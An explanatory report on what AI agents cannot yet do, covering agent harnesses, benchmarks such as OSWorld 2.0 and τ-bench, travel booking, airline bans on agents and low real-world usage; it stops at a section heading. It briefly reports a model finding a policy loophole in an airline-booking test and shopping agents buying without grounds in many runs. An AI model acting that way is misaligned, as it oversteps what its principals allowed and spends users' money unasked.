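# What AI Agents Still Cannot Do, from Booking Travel to Long Real-World Tasks, and What the Gaps Mean for Risk

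## What is an AI agent, and what counts as a gap in its abilities?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action, until it judges the task done. A chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, but an agent built on the same model can also open an airline's website, compare fares, enter the passenger's name and, if the user and the airline permit it, buy the ticket. Agents act through websites, files, email accounts, programming tools or a whole desktop computer, and developers sell them for software work, office work and everyday errands.

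The word "agent" is older than these products, and people use it loosely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Later definitions add planning, or goals that take many steps. Engineers now tend to use a plainer definition. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. None of these definitions requires a mind, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a robot can find its way around a room and work in it without having beliefs about the room that resemble a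 person's. Agency in this sense is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, in a changing environment, with little human direction.

### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. The text may contain good instructions, but, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) puts it, "to actually follow these instructions you need another process". In an agent, that process is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and memory and carries out its actions.

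Suppose a user asks an agent to move Friday's dinner from seven to eight. The harness assembles a text containing the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text and writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as the calendar and Friday's date. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated record and writes the next call, perhaps to the restaurant's booking page. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or when the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

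An agent gets a result back at each step, which lets it detect when something has gone wrong. These results also distinguish agents from what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps beforehand. A workflow can also change a dinner booking, and more predictably, but it can't choose different steps if the restaurant has moved to another booking site.

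How much the harness matters depends on the model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models in each of five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. The gap between the best and worst models in the same harness was typically 47.9 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst harnesses for the same model. Among the five strongest models, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. (Models picked for their high scores are bound to score close together, so this comparison somewhat understates how much the choice of model matters.) GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another, so a score describes the model and harness together.

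The record that the harness keeps has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limit hardly matters on short tasks, but it matters more on long ones because each tool call adds text to the record. In XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of lengthy computer work, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task.

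Recall also gets worse as the context window fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' design, which lets every token attend to every other. This means n tokens have n² pairwise relations, so a hundred thousand tokens have ten billion. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, but an agent can still lose track of a condition the user stated two hundred steps earlier.

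Harnesses have several ways around this. In compaction, the model summarises the record and starts again from the summary. An agent can also keep notes in a file outside the window, or hand part of the job to a sub-agent that starts with an empty window and reports back in a page or two. Each of these methods loses information, and Anthropic warns that compaction can discard a detail that turns out to matter later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also points out that a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go stale when a better model arrives. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. Some apparent limits of a model may therefore come from an outdated harness.

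### Agency as a matter of degree

It is more useful to ask how much agency a system has, and in what respect, than whether it is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems by autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. For the narrower question of which tasks an agent can finish, four more concrete measures work better: task length, breadth of tools, independence from human approval, and ability to cope with surprises.

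A task's length is easiest to express as the time a skilled person would need. The median task took a person about two minutes in the original OSWorld, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for computer use, and about 1.6 hours in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Researchers use task length to summarize a model's ability as a single number, the time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

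Breadth is harder to measure. One option is to count the applications a task involves, which average 2.44 in the newer OSWorld tasks and 1.35 in the old ones. But a count shows little about how different the applications are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a dispute over how to classify breadth. An influential scheme from 2023 sorts systems into narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider two categories too few and propose five levels, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task a human can.

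Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their scale of independence on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its user dictates. Independence is different from skill, since a developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask before every purchase.

Surprises are the main difference between real errands and test exercises. The Star's *OpenAI releases AI agent that helps book flights, order food for users* (2025) describes a small one in OpenAI's demonstration of Operator, its first browser agent, launched in January 2025. The agent could not find a San Francisco restaurant on the booking site OpenTable because the site was searching in Iowa. The user had earlier told it to search around a San Francisco postcode, so it changed the location and carried on. *OSWORLD 2.0* deliberately includes harder surprises. New emails arrive halfway through a task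 and change what the agent should do, and some records conflict in ways the agent can resolve only by asking the (simulated) user.

A system can rate high on one of these dimensions and low on another. A driverless taxi works for hours without human approval and handles unpredictable streets, but it can only drive.

### Four reasons why a task goes undone

An AI agent may fail to deliver a plane ticket for four reasons: it can't do the task, it succeeds only on some attempts, someone doesn't allow it to, or nobody has asked it to. Only the first two are gaps in the agent's abilities. The other two depend on the people and companies around it, and can change within a week even if the model stays the same.

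On November 11, 2026, CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported that the airline had cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United's terms still let search engines index its public pages but require AI agents to have written permission. If anything, the ban suggests that some agents can book flights, so it is not evidence that they lack this ability.

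A day later, the travel-technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. The user approved the booking and price in advance, the agent never saw the card number, and the payment system was set to halt any transaction that did not match the approval. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) notes that this was a demonstration with no date for a public service, and that the companies did not name the airline. The demonstration shows that new payment infrastructure can remove a payment barrier without a more capable model, but not how often such a booking would succeed.

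Developers also impose limits. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it had trained the agent to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep programs out), and to decline banking transactions. CAPTCHAs somewhat blur the division between what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do, because websites use a test of ability to enforce a rule about permission.

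Lack of demand is the explanation people most easily overlook, because a task that nobody delegates does not appear in usage figures. According to Koc and colleagues, Meta told investors in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its consumer agent, Muse. That shows what people want from Muse, or trust it with, but not whether it could do other tasks, such as their taxes.

A good test removes reasons an agent might not do a task that have nothing to do with ability. The tester assigns the task, so lack of demand is not a factor. *OSWORLD 2.0* also removes the question of permission by running its own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid the blocks that live sites put up against automated visitors, though this means the agent is never tested on the live web. Repeated attempts then help to distinguish inability from unreliability. Separating inability from lack of permission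 matters beyond product reviews because inability limits every user, including those who would ignore an airline's terms.

### How tests score an attempt

A hypothetical agent has three errands and tries each one three times. Each errand has four checkpoints, such as the right date, the right amount, the receipt attached and the form submitted.

| Errand | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
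| Book a restaurant table | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| File an expense claim | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Move a dental appointment | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent satisfies, here 31 of 36, or 86%. Binary completion counts a try only if it meets every requirement. Five of the nine tries do, so the single-attempt success rate, written pass@1, is 56%. Repeat success, written pass^k, is the share of tasks the agent passes on all k tries. Only the restaurant booking qualifies, so pass^3 is 33%. Some authors also report pass@3, the share of tasks passed at least once in three tries, which here is 67%.

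All of these figures describe the same nine tries. The partial score overstates how useful the agent was, since a patient whose appointment has not moved gains nothing from three checkpoints out of four. Binary completion understates progress, since an agent that missed only the last step gets the same zero as one that never began. The two scores can differ widely in practice. The best agent in *OSWORLD 2.0* had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of tasks.

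If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. At 90% per try, the probability is 73% for three in a row and 35% for ten. Real sets of tasks don't follow this formula as closely because some tasks are harder than others. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts on ShellBench. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all three tries about 24% of the time and at least one about 95% of the time. Koc and colleagues measured 48.8% and 75.1%. So the agent succeeded every time on roughly half of the tasks, failed every time on a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. Inability and unreliability therefore seem to affect about equal shares of the tasks.

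That split is approximate. Three failures do not prove inability, since an agent with a one-in-three chance of completing a task will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Some of the variation also comes from the grading. Another AI model graded most of the tasks, and it agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of the individual judgements the researchers compared.

Strict marking can also make it hard to tell what a failure means. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and travel times, and to name the files that settled the budget and the timing. The agent picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent did not name the files. Those failures are fair because the request had asked for the files, but the agent had still found the group a suitable restaurant.

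### Travel booking as the stock example

Developers have used travel booking to demonstrate agents from the start. Booking a trip involves searching, comparing options, accounting for personal preferences and paying, and everyone knows what a successful booking looks like. Launch announcements show what a company offered, but not how often it worked.

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, and the first partners included the travel companies Expedia and KAYAK and the restaurant service OpenTable. According to Skift (2023), a travel-industry publication, the travel plugins gave users current information and links for booking on the companies' own sites, so customers still made the bookings themselves. For safety, OpenAI let its own browsing plugin fetch web pages but not submit forms.

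Plugins needed a special connection to each company, but the next generation of tools used the same screens as people. In October 2024 (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025), Anthropic demonstrated a version of Claude that looked at screenshots, moved the cursor and clicked. OpenAI followed with Operator on 23 January 2025, at first for American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator worked through buttons, menus and text fields. The trade outlet PhocusWire noted that OpenAI's launch post showed Operator handling a request to book the highest-rated day tour of Rome. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode".

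In 2026 agents became a mass-market product. Meta reported in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within six weeks of its launch. Google had begun a limited American test of hotel booking by August, according to *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026). On 29 September Booking.com introduced Lola, which can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). The same day, OpenAI launched agents that keep working between requests, which it described in *Introducing dots*. OpenAI said they could make travel arrangements, among other jobs, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

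On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. User approval is still part of the design. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

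## Can an AI agent book a trip today?

An AI agent can book a trip today if the airline allows it and a person is available to log in and approve the payment. It is harder to say how often the agent would book the right trip, because each of the best-known tests covers only one part of the job.

Suppose two parents in Chicago want to take their ten-year-old and their toddler to San Diego for five nights in April. They need round-trip flights and a hotel, and they want to spend no more than $3,500. They would pay extra for a nonstop flight because they hate changing planes with the toddler, but they don't think to tell the agent.

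### Finding out what the family wants

An agent that starts searching immediately may well return a cheap connecting flight through Denver. To do better, it has to ask about something the parents left out.

The nearest recent test of this skill involved shopping rather than travel. On November 5, 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) published results for 22 AI models from 12 developers. Each model made three attempts at each of 15 purchases, such as a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The simulated shopper was also an AI agent, with a list of needs (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). For example, a television might have to work with a child's games console and come with a 30-day return window. The shopper volunteered some of these needs and left the model to draw out the others. To pass, the model had to uncover every need and then make the right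 decision, which was to buy nothing if no product fitted.

Overall, the models passed 57.2% of their runs. Agents based on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse tied for first place with 82.2%, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and the best OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The worst model passed 28.9%. Each model had only 45 runs, and first and third place were three runs apart, so the order at the top is weak evidence of which agent is best.

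The agent still made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs. This means that in about 23% of all runs, an agent spent the shopper's money without good grounds. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper anyway. Visa's rule is meant to exclude lucky guesses, so an agent that happened to book our family a nonstop flight without asking would fail, even though the family would be happy with the flight.

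With demand and permission out of the picture, these failures reflect what the models can do and how reliably they do it. Unreliability accounts for a good part of them. In 34.2% of cases a model passed all three tries at a purchase. If models always succeeded at the purchases they were able to make, that figure would be close to the overall pass rate of 57.2%. The numbers imply instead that about two in five successful runs came from a model that failed the same purchase on another try. (蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reported slightly lower figures in Taiwan a week later, 56.6% overall and 33% for all three tries. The difference doesn't change the picture.)

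Visa also found that the five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of runs, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. A gap was to be expected, because uncovering the needs was a condition of passing. The comparison by price is more informative. The five models that were most expensive to run passed 67.1% of runs, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. A family that uses a free or cheap agent can therefore expect worse service than the headline scores suggest.

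Visa sells payment services for AI agents, so it gains if customers conclude that agents are promising but need a trusted company behind them. The test also covered only the choice of a product, though Visa plans to add checkout and payment later. Still, the method is sound enough to show that current models often fail to ask the question that matters. Users can partly get around this by giving more detail in their request, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The parents, for example, could type "nonstop only".

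### Searching and comparing

Finding flights and hotels is the easy part, and few companies object to it. Comparing them is harder because the choices depend on each other. Suppose the agent finds connecting flights at $290 per person return, nonstop flights at $410, a hotel near the beach at $400 a night and a plainer one at $350. The connecting flights and the beach hotel come to $3,160. Nonstop flights raise the total to $3,640, which is over budget, so the agent has to switch to the plainer hotel, which brings it down to $3,390. The agent then finds that two checked bags cost $40 each in each direction, which adds $160 and puts the plan over budget again.

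In 2024, language models were very bad at planning trips. TravelPlanner, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, contains 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days, along with a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights. A plan passed only if it met every requirement in the request, such as the budget or room type, and several common-sense ones, such as not repeating a restaurant. GPT-4 passed 0.6% of the time. Even when it received all the necessary information in advance, it passed only 4.4% of the time, so searching was not the main problem.

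Newer methods have beaten those scores. In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported solving more than 98% of the problems with Gemini 1.5, which is itself long out of date. In their method, Mind Evolution, the model writes many candidate plans, a program checks each one against the requirements, and the model revises and combines the better ones. Other researchers passed 90% by having a model translate the request into formal constraints for a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all of them. TravelPlanner is therefore close to saturation, at least for systems with this kind of help.

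Both methods need a list of requirements that a program can check. The nonstop flight is on that list only if the agent has found out about it, so an agent could score nearly perfectly on TravelPlanner and still book the wrong trip. The database also stays fixed while the agent works, whereas a real airline may sell the last four seats while the agent is comparing options.

An agent might also do better than a person at comparing trips. The consultancy Bain argues that unaided travellers face too many options, compare them on too few points and fixate on the headline price, while agents can weigh fares, extras and constraints together. People overlook costs like the baggage fee in the example, but an agent that overlooks the fee too has no advantage. Bain's argument is about what agents could do, though, and the firm advises companies on such changes.

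### Filling in the forms

The agent now has to enter four names and dates of birth, choose seats, decline the travel insurance and reach the payment page. Bain tested agents on airline bookings and counted reaching that page as success. Stopping there is understandable, since going further means buying tickets. But an agent can reach the payment page with the wrong date or a misspelt surname, and most of the obstacles outside the model come up on the way to that page or just after it.

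One of these obstacles is the bot-detection software that websites use. Shops and airlines have long had reason to keep out bots, many of which copy prices or test stolen cards. When Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, it acknowledged that such software can block legitimate agents by mistake. The protocol lets approved agents send merchants information that distinguishes them from malicious bots. Sites can also mistake agents for people. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that banks and airlines find it increasingly difficult to distinguish their human customers from those customers' AI assistants. An agent's chance of getting through a website therefore depends partly on how the site classifies it, which has little to do with how well the agent can fill in a form.

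Two-factor login is another obstacle. The parents have frequent-flyer accounts, and when someone signs in from an unfamiliar device, the airline may send a code to their phone. An agent without access to the phone has to stop and ask them for the code. The parents could give it access to their messages, but then anyone who took over the agent would have both the password and the code, so the second factor would no longer protect the account. Bank of America warned its customers in early November never to share their user IDs and passwords with agents.

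In most of these cases, the agent stops because it doesn't have permission to continue. A more capable model would not solve this problem, and one that got around the checks would itself be a concern.

### When the airline refuses

Suppose the best nonstop flight is on United. The agent might have bought it before November, when the airline banned such purchases. *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights* (Corry, 2026) reports that United was the first major American airline to impose such a ban, which also covers managing a booking. The family can still use AI to find and compare flights, but a person has to complete the checkout and the check-in.

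Booking through a travel agency doesn't get around the rule, because the restrictions cover agencies and aggregators as well as the airline's own website and app, according to United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). The trade site Auton AI News reports that United also changed its contract of carriage, the agreement between airline and passenger, and reserved the right to cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent makes (Cross, *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, 2026). So the family could lose their seats even after an agent receives a confirmation number.

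United is concerned that sharing a password with an assistant can expose sensitive information, and that an assistant may buy something, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles when the customer didn't intend it. It also says assistants could break federal rules, including one that requires a human to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items such as explosives.

The concern about passwords and unintended purchases is reasonable, given how often Visa's simulated shoppers ended up with a purchase the agent could not justify. The check-in rule is a weaker reason for banning bookings. It would justify making a parent answer the baggage question the day before the flight, but it has no obvious bearing on who buys the ticket in January. There is also a commercial motive. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between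 the airline and its customers. Aviation Week reports that airlines more widely worry that if agents control shopping and booking, the airlines will lose influence over prices, loyalty schemes and the sale of extras. An agent that reliably adds up baggage fees helps our family, but an airline might well prefer that customers not notice the fees until later.

The scope of the ban is still unclear. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, observes that its broad wording could also cover tools that search for seats bookable with miles. Southern reports that United's terms also prohibit grounding, which means basing an AI system's answers on United's data. This is in tension with the assurance that travellers may still use AI to compare flights. However, United can still permit some agents, perhaps on terms that suit it.

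While United relies on its contract with customers, Amazon has gone to court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon complained that the agent entered without Amazon's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customer had given permission but Amazon had not. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, and neither decision settled the case. If Amazon's view prevails, a user's consent will not be enough to let an agent into the user's own account, and other companies could shut agents out by much the same means as United.

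The agent can prepare everything and leave the last few buttons for one of the parents to press, which takes only a few minutes. But the agent has not done the whole task, so it would score zero on a test that gives no partial credit.

### Paying, and paying for mistakes

Agents can already pay where merchants cooperate. In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced live purchases in Europe in which agents chose products on participating merchants' websites and started the payment, within limits the cardholders had set. Like the Travelport demonstration, these purchases were arranged with willing partners, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would fare at a website picked at random.

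Payment rules also differ by country. PPC Land reports that European rules require extra authentication for card payments, often through 3D Secure, a system in which the cardholder's bank asks for confirmation. If our family were booking a hotel in Spain, the bank might send a request to a parent's phone, and the agent would have to wait for a response.

Most agents wait for approval before buying. Visa expects people to approve the majority of agents' purchases at first, according to a June report carried by Fortune (2026). Visa's Jack Forestell suggested that after a thousand approvals, the agent could ask whether the user wants it to stop checking. That would be convenient, but a thousand correct purchases of printer paper are poor evidence that an agent will book a $3,400 holiday correctly, and a user who has approved that many requests may no longer be reading them carefully.

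Suppose the agent books the flights for May instead of April. If a parent approved a page with the wrong month on it, the airline will presumably treat the mistake as the parent's. If the agent went beyond what the parent approved, the developer, the bank, the airline and the family can each blame the others. Roberts reports that nobody has settled who should pay when an agent makes a rogue purchase or commits fraud. In a survey in Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), acquirers, the banks that handle payments for merchants, reported 92% confidence that they could adapt their existing systems. The index describes standards for liability and certification as still far from consistent. The 92% figure comes from companies rating their own readiness, but payment systems do seem to be ahead of the rules about who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

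US federal rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the customer books at least a week before departure. This gives American travellers some protection against a booking for the wrong month, but only if someone notices the mistake in time.

### Confirming and rebooking

A careful agent would therefore open the confirmation email and compare it with the request, checking that all four names are right, that the hotel booking begins on the night the flight lands, and that the seats are together. An agent can easily skip this step because the website has already shown a thank-you page. An agent can also make the right choice but leave out something the user asked for, as most did in ShellBench's restaurant task. The travel and shopping tests described so far end before this point, so they don't show how often agents check a booking after making it.

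Then the airline cancels the flight home. The agent has to notice the message, find four seats on another flight, and work out whether the family should accept the replacement or ask for a refund. It may need to add a hotel night, which would cost more than the parents have approved. It also has to remember, perhaps three months after the first conversation, that they don't want to change planes.

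In the best-known test of such problems, τ-bench, the agent works for the airline rather than the traveler. Yao and colleagues at the customer-service company Sierra introduced the test in 2024. The agent talks to a simulated customer, has to follow a written policy on changes and refunds, and can look up and alter bookings in a database. Afterward, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks of the successor, τ²-bench. Models have improved a great deal since then, so 70% is probably not the limit of what they can do now.

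Flaws in the test also make the early scores hard to trust. A later review found flaws in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In a separate check in 2025, Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of them, slightly more than GPT-4o. In many tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent produces by doing nothing. An airline can't learn much from a score of 35% on such a test about whether to use the agent.

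Failures on the test can also mislead. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket. The policy did not allow changes to such tickets, so the expected answer was a refusal. The model instead offered to upgrade the customer to a better cabin and then change the flight, both of which the policy allowed, and the benchmark counted this as a failure. A passenger would consider this excellent service, but an airline might consider it a loophole and would want to know what others the agent might find.

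There is less evidence about the family's own agent. τ-bench gives the agent it tests direct access to the airline's records and a complete copy of its rules. The family's agent has neither, and if it booked with United, the ban on managing reservations would stop it from making the change. It could fail because it can't do the task, can't do it reliably, or isn't allowed to, and the published scores don't show which cause is most common.

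### Why so few people use agents for errands

Hardly anyone uses AI agents to book rides, food deliveries or places to stay, whatever the agents can do. During the week of Halloween 2026, outside agents booked four Uber rides and about 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. The figures come from Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, and appear in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026). DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, estimated that agents had brought his company "maybe several hundred orders in total" since they began. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number that come from agents "very non-material".

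These figures don't show how often agents succeed. Uber did not disclose how many people had asked an agent for a ride or how many requests failed partway, according to 爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese technology site. The analysis also says that ChatGPT and Claude hand the user over to Uber's own app for the final booking, so even the four rides may have required the user to complete some steps. The count could also be too low, because companies have trouble telling agents from customers, and an agent using the ordinary website under a customer's login might pass for the customer. But even if Uber missed 99% of agent rides, the true number would be only 400.

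Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, attributes this to how quickly people can already order. The median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. Telling an agent what to order, waiting for it and approving the result could easily take longer. This explanation is convincing for rides. It also fits with agents placing more food orders than ride orders, although a 40-second difference is far too small to account for a ratio of 125 to one. It doesn't work for travel, because comparing flights and hotels for a family of four can take an evening. If saving time were the main attraction, Airbnb should be getting many more bookings from agents than Uber gets ride orders from them.

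Chesky's explanation for Airbnb is that people enjoy planning trips. He told analysts that 80% of travellers like researching trips, and that they want to look at photos and decide with their companions. This is surely partly right, but it explains only part of the job. Few people enjoy typing passport numbers or finding a new flight after a cancellation, and travellers could do the browsing themselves and leave the rest to an agent. Chesky also has a reason to play down general-purpose agents, because Airbnb is building its own agent and eventually wants it to help guests plan entire trips.

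A third possible explanation is distrust. In a Harris Poll survey for Visa in May 2026, only 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The share rose to 61% when the question specified that Visa would secure the transaction, though Visa has a commercial interest in that result. Distrust probably keeps many people away, but it can't account for numbers this low. If nearly a quarter of consumers were willing to let AI pay, agents should have booked far more than four rides. Either people are more cautious in practice than in surveys, or most of those who are willing have no use for the service.

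It is also early, since Muse and dots launched only in September and habits take longer than that to change. But Muse quickly gained millions of users, many of whom were willing to involve it in shopping but didn't use it to call a car.

Customers also don't seem to object to AI as such. Uber Eats has a feature that fills a shopping basket from a photo of a handwritten list, and Khosrowshahi said these baskets are roughly twice the average size. People with long lists are more likely to use the feature, so it may not be making anyone buy more. But it does save tedious typing, and it works inside an app that already has the customer's address and card, while a general-purpose agent has to make up for lacking both.

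Low use is therefore weak evidence that agents can't do these errands. For rides, lack of demand is enough to explain it. For trips, where an agent could save people hours, it is hard to tell how much of the low use comes from low demand, doubts about reliability or restrictions by companies. Airbnb plans to start releasing its own agent early in 2027, which will have full access to its listings and won't need to get past its bot checks. If guests use it widely, that would suggest that lack of access and trust had held them back more than the pleasure of planning.

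## How much long computer work can agents finish?

Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours. It completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the maintained version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes about two minutes. Both tests use a real desktop, and both figures come from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the June 2026 paper that introduced the newer test.

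Agents have nearly saturated the short test. By August the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) passed 90.2% of it.

OSWorld 2.0 is probably hard for reasons besides length. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes tasks with an average of nine subgoals, each depending on earlier ones, spread over three or four applications. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on them, only about eight points below its score on the original OSWorld. In OSWorld 2.0, the agent also has to work out much of the information it needs from files, messages and old records, which can conflict or change.

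### An expense claim with a long list of checkpoints

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system. The agent has to read a PDF of the reimbursement rules, already open on the screen, to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload. It then has to fill in a form on an outdated web portal. To find the right amount, it has to match receipts and e-tickets in a Gmail inbox with travel charges in a Chase bank account. The form also requires employee details that the user didn't provide, which the agent can find in an earlier expense report.

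While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent must ask the simulated user about it before reviewing and submitting the claim. An agent that did everything except read the late email would produce an incorrect claim that looked fine.

The other 107 tasks range from visa applications to video editing. Annotators trained by the research group wrote about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible. Only ten tasks change while the agent works, as with the late email, and only six require it to ask the user for help. Many more require combining evidence from several sources (46 tasks) or depend on something the user never mentions (43).

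The researchers run the websites themselves, so their programs can inspect the final state of the form, the mailbox and the files. The programs compare that state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. AI judges decide 11.5% of the total score, on questions such as whether an edited image looks right.

Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is an average of uneven results, so it doesn't mean the agent typically got halfway through a task. The 20.6% of tasks it completed contributed 20.6 points. The other 34.2 points came from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, so the agent earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it failed (34.2 ÷ 79.4), and many of those were far from finished. If the agent had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a 54.8% chance, it would have completed about one task in eleven million. It completed far more because the checkpoints it passed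 were concentrated in particular tasks.

Completion also fell as tasks got longer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Among the models with results broken down by task length, none completed more than 10% of the tasks that take about 2.25 to 2.75 hours, and none completed a longer one. Each of these bands contains few tasks, so the percentages are rough. But both models failed more than three-quarters of even the shorter tasks, which again suggests that length is only part of the problem.

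Failed attempts also added to the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed only 13% of tasks but cost about $25 per attempt, or less than $200 per completed task. A real user would also have to spend time finding out which tasks the agent had finished.

### Newer models and newer versions of the test

Agents have improved a lot since June. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% completion and a 77.7% partial score on its *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard. By the same arithmetic as before, the tasks it failed earned 60% of the credit on average, so it also got further before failing. However, a second entry for the same model at the same effort setting shows 31.4% completion, so it is safer to say that Opus 5 completes about 31% to 44% of tasks than to rely on the higher figure.

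Steel, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% completion. Steel warns that this result is not directly comparable with the official ones because Anthropic used modified tasks and grading.

The newest figures are partial scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on an offline set of tasks from OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. Some of the apparent progress comes from the change of test, because models that took both versions scored higher on the new set. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the new set and 77.9% on the old one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% and 72.6%.

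Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% is consistent with a range of completion rates. If it earned between 60% and 75% of the credit on the tasks it failed, it completed between 57% and 73% of the set. This rough estimate suggests that the best agents may now finish more than half of these tasks.

Agents can also be faster than people. OpenAI reported that, in simulations of response times, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. The median time for a person is 1.6 hours, although a person would presumably finish more of the tasks.

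### Everyday requests in messy folders

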